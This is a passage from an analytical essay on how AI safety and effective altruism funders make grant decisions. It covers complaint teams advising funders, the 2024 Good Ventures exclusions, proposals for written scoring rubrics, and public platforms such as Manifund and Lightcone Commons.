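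The grant became controversial in 2023, after a public post about the complaints. One forum user was shocked, thinking the fund had given the money to Nonlinear itself. The head of EA Funds explained that the money had gone to the new agency's own company and had never passed through Nonlinear. He added that the fund would very probably not have asked for a contract without the team's advice. The user agreed that this was much less of a problem.

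This is a difficult case for Yellow's rule. The team could not publish the complaints because the people who made them were unwilling at the time. If it had dropped them, the three founders would probably have had no contract. The contract was a useful middle step that addressed a specific risk without revealing the complaints or punishing people nobody had complained about. Its protection is limited, though, because a contract can settle who owns a project but does much less about how people treat each other.

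### Should a complaints team advise funders?

Critics on the forum objected to the team both receiving complaints and advising funders. People contact such a team when something has gone wrong, so it hears mostly negative reports, some of which may be exaggerated or false. One critic imagined a socially awkward person who accidentally makes someone uncomfortable at an event and later applies for a grant. The team might mention the report, and the grantmaker might assume the worst. Another critic worried that people with a complaint against a funder might not trust a team that also advised that funder.

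The head of EA Funds replied that he thought the team rarely gave input on grants, and that its input was almost always helpful when it did. Typically, the team would say that several people had felt uncomfortable around an applicant and advise against funding that person for in-person community building. It would not normally comment on whether a local group had a good strategy.

That example partly answers the objection, because the warning concerns work that would put the applicant in a similar situation again. It would be a poor reason to deny the same person funding for research done alone at home. One commenter was glad that the team warned funders about misconduct, but had heard of at least three cases that went further. In these, the commenter said, the team's staff planned to recommend against funding any coordinator for a particular group, or an organizer felt pressure to follow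 the staff's advice for fear of losing a grant. These reports are second-hand and may concern funders other than EA Funds. Still, an organizer who asks the team for confidential advice needs to know whether the team might also advise the organizer's funder.

### Fear of exclusion

Applicants who can't see what funders say to each other may also worry that criticizing a funder will cost them money. Zhang acknowledged that this is a risk when a field has only one or a few funders. One research group that interviewed experts about EA funding kept critics of large grantmakers anonymous by default, to protect them from a backlash. The group also said that criticizing EA Funds was against its own interests, because it might need a grant itself. This is good evidence that people are afraid, but it doesn't show that funders have retaliated.

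The best-documented dispute about exclusion concerns Open Philanthropy. In 2024 Good Ventures, the Moskovitz–Tuna foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, announced that it was leaving a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. Open Philanthropy had already told the grantees directly affected. It named one area that Good Ventures would not enter, research on whether digital minds could matter morally. It did not publish a full list, so forum users pieced one together in the comments.

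Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, said the new policy was more like a blacklist. A funder that leaves one area can still support an organisation's work in another. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, but Habryka understood that Open Philanthropy could no longer give Lightcone a grant. He concluded that the policy excluded people for their associations, methods or opinions, however useful their other work was.

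Moskovitz did not really deny that the exclusion was broad. He wrote that he could not know every grantee, felt responsible for what they did with his money, and had needed "broad strokes" to leave the areas that were causing problems. He said of the rationalist community, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," even if funding it would do good on balance. Habryka thanked him for the explanation and said the original announcement was unclear but not a lie.

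An announced restriction tells applicants what a funder will not support, so they can look elsewhere, whereas a secret blacklist excludes particular people or organisations without telling them. Good Ventures' 2024 policy was somewhere in between, because the funder announced that it was leaving some areas but did not publicly specify all the boundaries. Nobody has produced a secret list of names, and Moskovitz's explanation describes a decision to avoid a community. But for a member of that community with a good AI safety project, the result might be much the same as being blacklisted.

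Habryka later made wider claims, labelled partly as speculation. They included a claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of center, and a list of people and organisations that Habryka thought could no longer get its money. Habryka was quite uncertain about one organisation on the list, Redwood Research. According to Manifund, Coefficient has since committed more than $70 million to it over two years, so either the guess was wrong or the policy changed. Outsiders who try to infer a blacklist from a funder's silence will make mistakes like this.

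Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy made a similar point in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (November 2024). He wrote that the organisation turned down most opportunities for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular rejections were wrong. It had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on major questions. It also advised more than 20 other donors, who had supported some of the organisations that Good Ventures had dropped.

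When a reader asked about Good Ventures, Muehlhauser confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said that the boundaries were fuzzy but much narrower than Habryka had claimed, and that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work. The reader had argued that such a large funder should say clearly when it rules out a type of work, because people choose careers and other donors choose projects partly on that basis. This seems right, and a funder can disclose such exclusions without discussing any individual applicant.

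Good Ventures has since relaxed some of its restrictions. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy said the foundation would again consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy. In 2026, Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round. Manifund reports that he also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Habryka's Lightcone Commons. That money is for projects the platform's evaluators recommend, so it doesn't show whether Lightcone itself could now get a grant from Coefficient.

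## Would written criteria and open records work better?

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued on the EA Forum that AI safety funders should choose grants by written criteria, as many other foundations do. He had a personal stake because he ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress on AI safety, and five funders had rejected it: Open Philanthropy, LTFF, SFF, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. By the time he wrote, the Center could not pay any staff and had ceased operations.

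### What the funders told him

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. It thought highly of the Center's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". It also thought the Center's lobbying record was better than expected but still below the especially high bar it set for advocacy groups, whose less favorable tax treatment makes donations scarce. Longview wrote that the Center was doing good work, but that its donors couldn't fund every promising opportunity in AI policy. Macroscopic decided against a grant after talking to its advisers.

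LTFF sent a form letter saying it had too many applications to give feedback, so Green-Lowe asked individual managers. One had worked at the Center, but this doesn't seem to have helped. He thought political advocacy was generally unpromising. He repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did. Another manager worried that the Center was conflating unreliable AI with AI that might kill everyone, and that it would give up honesty for influence.

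SFF forwarded anonymous comments from its recommenders and allowed one round of follow-up questions. One recommender admitted to not being a Washington insider and to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Asking people who knew more was sensible, but the Center could not tell from the comment whether those people had worked with it or only heard about it, or whether any of them belonged to a rival group.

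The funders may have been right to reject the Center, but Green-Lowe complained that he never learned what would have counted as success, such as how many edits to bills or meetings with congressional staff $2 million should buy. Open Philanthropy published six criteria for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but without weights. Green-Lowe could connect the funder's rejection email to at most three of them.

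He thought the funders' hiring was partly to blame. He looked up the staff who worked on AI safety grants at all five and found nobody who had been a grantmaker outside effective altruism. Six had worked at mainstream charities, but in other roles such as fundraising. These work histories don't show that the staff are bad at making grants.

### How a rubric would work

Green-Lowe had spent five years at HomeBase, an organisation that ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. HomeBase scored applications using a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each, and applicants could read it in advance. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, three for enrolling its clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. When a criterion needed judgment, HomeBase divided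 it into parts and asked independent judges which parts the applicant had met. It then averaged the judges' ratings, ranked the applications and published the scores.

Green-Lowe wanted AI safety funders to do much the same. They would announce their goals, budget, criteria and point system before anyone applied, and afterwards give every applicant a decision with reasons. A grantmaker who thought an applicant's point total was misleading could ignore it, but would have to write down why.

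Written criteria and open records could limit the effect of a private warning. In an invented example, an applicant needs 70 points out of 100, of which ten are for reliability. Three judges give totals of 76, 73 and 70, an average of 73. The third judge then hears that the applicant is unreliable and takes off eight points for reliability, so the average falls to about 70.3 and the application still passes. If all three judges hear the warning and take off eight points, the average falls to 65 and the application fails. But anyone who reads the score sheets can see that reliability made the difference, and can ask the judges how they know.

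A judge who distrusts an applicant may also mark down their strategic judgment without noticing, though. Ten points are far too few for fraud, because a dishonest applicant could lose all ten and still score 90. Funders would need a separate rule for serious misconduct, and they would still have to protect witnesses.

A rubric does not make the judges independent, because many of the people qualified to score a technical AI safety proposal will know the applicant. Green-Lowe argues that a biased judge would have to lie about whether the application met the written criteria, which most people who work at charities would find distasteful. This is plausible if the criterion is a number of published papers, but much less so if it is good judgment, which a friend may sincerely see in an applicant when nobody else does. Funders with rubrics would still need rules on recusal.

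The larger problem is that AI safety has few results as easy to count as apartments. Green-Lowe himself argues that funders get too little feedback to learn which AI governance grants worked, and that citations are weak evidence of whether a paper made the world safer. But this also makes it hard to decide how many points anything should be worth. One LTFF manager suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe, so that a project that lowered the risk by 0.01% would score 100. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guesses. Green-Lowe thought even a rough order-of-magnitude estimate would help.

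His best argument is that people can criticize a written rubric. He found one from the foundation Ability Central that gave five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that a project was necessary. He thought this was a mistake, and he could say so only because the foundation had published its criteria. If an AI safety funder gives too much weight to people its staff get along with, outsiders have no similar document to criticize.

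### The grantmakers' replies

One grantmaker feared that applicants would tailor their work to earn points. If funders counted meetings in Congress, for example, groups might schedule hundreds of low-quality ones. Green-Lowe would also award points for the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total score roughly matched what the funder wanted. He compared this to restaurant inspections, where the easiest way to pass is usually to clean the kitchen.

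But a meeting with a congressional aide, unlike a clean kitchen, matters only if it changes something later, so a group could do well on the criterion without achieving anything. Adding points for quality would help but would also bring back some of the subjective judgment that Green-Lowe wanted to limit.

An LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, though Green-Lowe had found several that did. The manager said that LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles, so it had no criteria that applied to all of them. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager publish their own. This would have preserved the variety, but applicants did not know which manager would evaluate them, so they would have had to prepare for every manager's criteria.

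Lack of time is a stronger objection to rubrics for small funds than for large ones. Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance alone. Green-Lowe calculated that about half a percent of that money, a twentieth of a foundation's normal overhead, would pay for a couple of full-time staff to work on rubrics. LTFF gave about $9 million in the year to March 2023, and half a percent of that would have been only $45,000. If three judges had each spent half an hour on every one of LTFF's 878 applications that year, they would have needed about 1,300 hours in total.

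Green-Lowe proposed hiring more people. Habryka replied in the comments that very few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers. Many are willing to work about ten hours a week, but the fund has to spend as long assessing their judgment as it would for full-time grantmakers, and they tend to leave sooner. Suspicions about self-dealing also make it hard for nonprofits to offer competitive salaries. Green-Lowe asked whether experienced grantmakers from other fields could assess budgets and performance targets while part-time advisers answered the technical questions. This seems worth trying because the newcomers would have few friends among the applicants, though the advisers would probably have many.

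Green-Lowe also suggested that medium-sized donors hire an analyst to write criteria and run one grant round, which he thought might take three months and cost $50,000. He said this could start to make sense for a donor giving $100,000 if the analyst's choices did twice as much good. That donor would only break even, because half the money would go to the analyst. For a donor giving $1 million, the analyst would cost 5% of the budget, so the grants would need to be only slightly better.

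He advised readers with friends at the big funders to press them about all this at parties and co-working sessions. That may well have been the most effective method available, which would support his complaint.

### Public listings

Other proposals would open up the records without changing how grantmakers score. Three platforms do this to different degrees.

| Platform | Who can see a negative comment? | Can the applicant answer it? |
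|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Anyone, if the critic posts it on the project's page | Yes, on the same page |
| grantmaking.ai (launch plan) | Anyone | Yes, in the public discussion |
| Lightcone Commons | Funders, evaluators or others on the platform, but not applicants | Only if someone tells them about it |

Manifund's public proposals let outsiders see what donors are choosing between. But its regranting program, in which donors give budgets to individuals who pick the projects, still depends on who those individuals know. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* advertised the regrantors' personal networks as a way to find opportunities that established funders might miss. That is an advantage, but readers of the website can't see who was outside those networks.

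Manifund's *Trace* is a database of AI safety grants, compiled from public sources, that readers can browse by funder and recipient. This should make it easier to notice when a funder keeps supporting the same people. The database cannot include rejected applications or personal ties that funders have kept private.

A more ambitious database, grantmaking.ai, launched in April 2026. Its founders complained that new donors can't find out what experienced grantmakers think, because those opinions stay in private conversations. They planned a public profile for every AI safety organisation, independent researcher and project. Those profiled could add how long their money would last and where else they had applied. The founders also planned a "trust and signal layer", where experienced reviewers would publish their top picks with reasons and other people could comment or endorse.

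Up-to-date profiles would clear up some misunderstandings. In a forum discussion about projects that seemed short of money, a Coefficient grantmaker suggested that some might just have won approval for a huge Coefficient grant that few people knew about yet. But in other cases the grantmaker knew of "specific information that makes me bearish". People are unlikely to put such information in their own profiles.

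The founders also planned a $1 million round with Manifund, in grants of $5,000–50,000, enough for 20 to 200 projects. All applications, reviews and decisions would be public. But the announcement identified the main backer only as "Anchor Funder", so applicants could not check whether that donor had ties to the grantees.

Public reviews let an applicant correct a mistake, and they give unknown reviewers a chance to show good judgment and perhaps become grantmakers. But reviewers will probably praise more freely than they criticize. If a project has no endorsements, a donor can't tell whether the reviewers thought it was bad or had never looked at it. Well-connected applicants will also collect endorsements more easily. The reviews would therefore record much of the existing informal reputation, though donors could at least see who vouched for whom.

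One grantmaker suggested a simpler option, a discussion channel that anyone could read but only grantmakers could post in. This grantmaker said they would be happy to share their thoughts with applicants and everyone else 97% of the time. The other 3% of cases probably include many of the warnings that people are arguing about.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opens its records to funders but mostly not to applicants. Evaluators rank the projects they would support, and funders can rank the evaluators they trust, choose projects themselves, or both. *Lightcone Commons* promises funders access to all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money. Funders can also read or watch debates between evaluators. A donor who would once have called a few acquaintances can now compare several detailed opinions and see where they conflict.

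Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so a $20 million round could give them up to $400,000 to share. This pays for work that grantmakers often do in their spare time. But evaluators earn nothing directly for persuading a funder not to support a bad project.

Nobody on the platform can veto a grant, so an applicant needs only one enthusiast to get funded, as at SFF. This can protect an applicant from a rumor that puts off everyone else, but it also exposes the platform to the unilateralist's curse.

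Applicants have much less protection. Evaluators can keep a written assessment private, share it with selected people or show it to everyone on the platform except applicants. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders and evaluators may also show an application to outside references, and may publicly reveal that the person applied. Applicants can edit their proposals at any time, but they can't correct an error they don't know about. Evaluators in later rounds will be able to see earlier comments if the writers made them broadly visible, so they may still see the error when the person next applies.

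For applicants, this is rather like a whisper network that keeps written records. The records are an improvement on gossip, because evaluators who have heard the same complaint can compare notes and find out whether it came from one person. But they could also preserve very poor evidence. One reader of the launch post recommended a popular book about disturbed and manipulative personalities, saying it would help grantmakers recognise grifters. If an evaluator wrote an amateur personality diagnosis in an assessment, the applicant could not contest it.

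Some of the secrecy is justified. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the only requirement for taking part was being trusted to respect necessary confidentiality. If applicants could read everything, evaluators might move their franker comments to private messages, where funders couldn't see them either. Lightcone could instead send applicants anonymous feedback and let them reply, as SFF did with the Center for AI Policy, at least when the feedback would not reveal its source.

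Reputation also affects who becomes an evaluator. Habryka selects them personally, unless a funder brings its own evaluators. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* explained that an earlier Lightcone program chose its roughly five evaluators partly for their networks, which included applicants and references. *The commons without the tragedy*, on the Lightcone Commons website, criticizes funders who "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees", but also promises evaluators "with strong reputations". A donor who doesn't know the field may still have to ask around about whom to trust, although Habryka recommends spending about ten hours on the evaluators' work first.

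The platform makes it easier for a stranger to get into a round, because applicants don't need a Speculation Grant first. But Habryka dropped SFF's practice of having at least one evaluator investigate every application. Lightcone's staff read every application and give each one initial ratings of one to five stars. One reader asked whether these ratings would significantly affect where the money went. They easily could, because a busy evaluator may never open an application rated one star.

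Lightcone has decided the first round's grants and published a report on what it funded. Readers can't tell from a list of funded projects alone whether knowing the applicants affected the choices.

### Judging the project without the person

*What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) proposes separating two questions that funders usually answer together: whether a project is worth doing, and whether the applicant is the right person to do it. Specialists would work out what the field needs and write detailed project plans. Funders would publish the plans, and people would apply to carry them out.

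The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, already does something like this. It pays $1,000 for ideas it publishes and $10,000 for full proposals. It also helps find funders and someone to lead the project, so the author doesn't have to want that job. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, is trying to make finding and planning such projects a full-time career.

This would help people who have good ideas but no reputation, especially if the funder hid the authors' names while judging the plans, though Kim does not propose that. It would do less for people who want to run a project. The funder would still have to judge whether a particular person could run the project, and references and private warnings matter most for that decision. Recruiters looking for a leader will also tend to start with people they know.

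One reader replied that people often do better work on their own ideas than on someone else's, but conceded that AIM, a charity incubator that matches founders with ideas, seems to do very well. Matching people with ideas probably suits a planned training program better than original research, where the idea is often hard to separate from the person who had it.

### Paying for results

A commenter on Kim's post, damc4, distrusted references altogether. damc4 argued that people have little incentive to be honest in them, and that a software engineer's former colleagues may not know whether that person could found an organisation. The commenter preferred to make many small grants, and thought funders should eventually switch to retroactive funding, which pays people for good work after they have done it. Judging finished work is much easier than predicting who will do it well.

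Retroactive funding would make rumors about competence largely irrelevant, because the funder could look at the work. But someone has to pay for the work in the meantime. If a project costs $34,600, LTFF's average grant, and has a 40% chance of earning a reward, the reward would have to be $86,500 for the researcher to break even on average. Even then, 60% of such researchers would lose their money. People with savings could take that risk more easily than the students and recent graduates LTFF often funded. An investor could cover the costs in return for a share of the reward, but would probably begin by asking other people about the researcher.

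A researcher who gets nothing for a failure and faces no penalty for doing harm also has a reason to gamble. Funders might reduce this problem by refusing to reward lucky results from reckless projects, but they would then have to judge the researcher's decisions as well as the outcome.

Lightcone Commons has a version that puts less risk on applicants. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to the project in the next round goes back into the budget. Funders can also enlarge the budgets of people whose grants turn out well. The applicant gets the money at the start, and the grantmaker's budget shrinks if the next round doesn't fund the project. But because the grantmaker can decide alone and within days, the quickest money may still go to people the grantmaker already knows.
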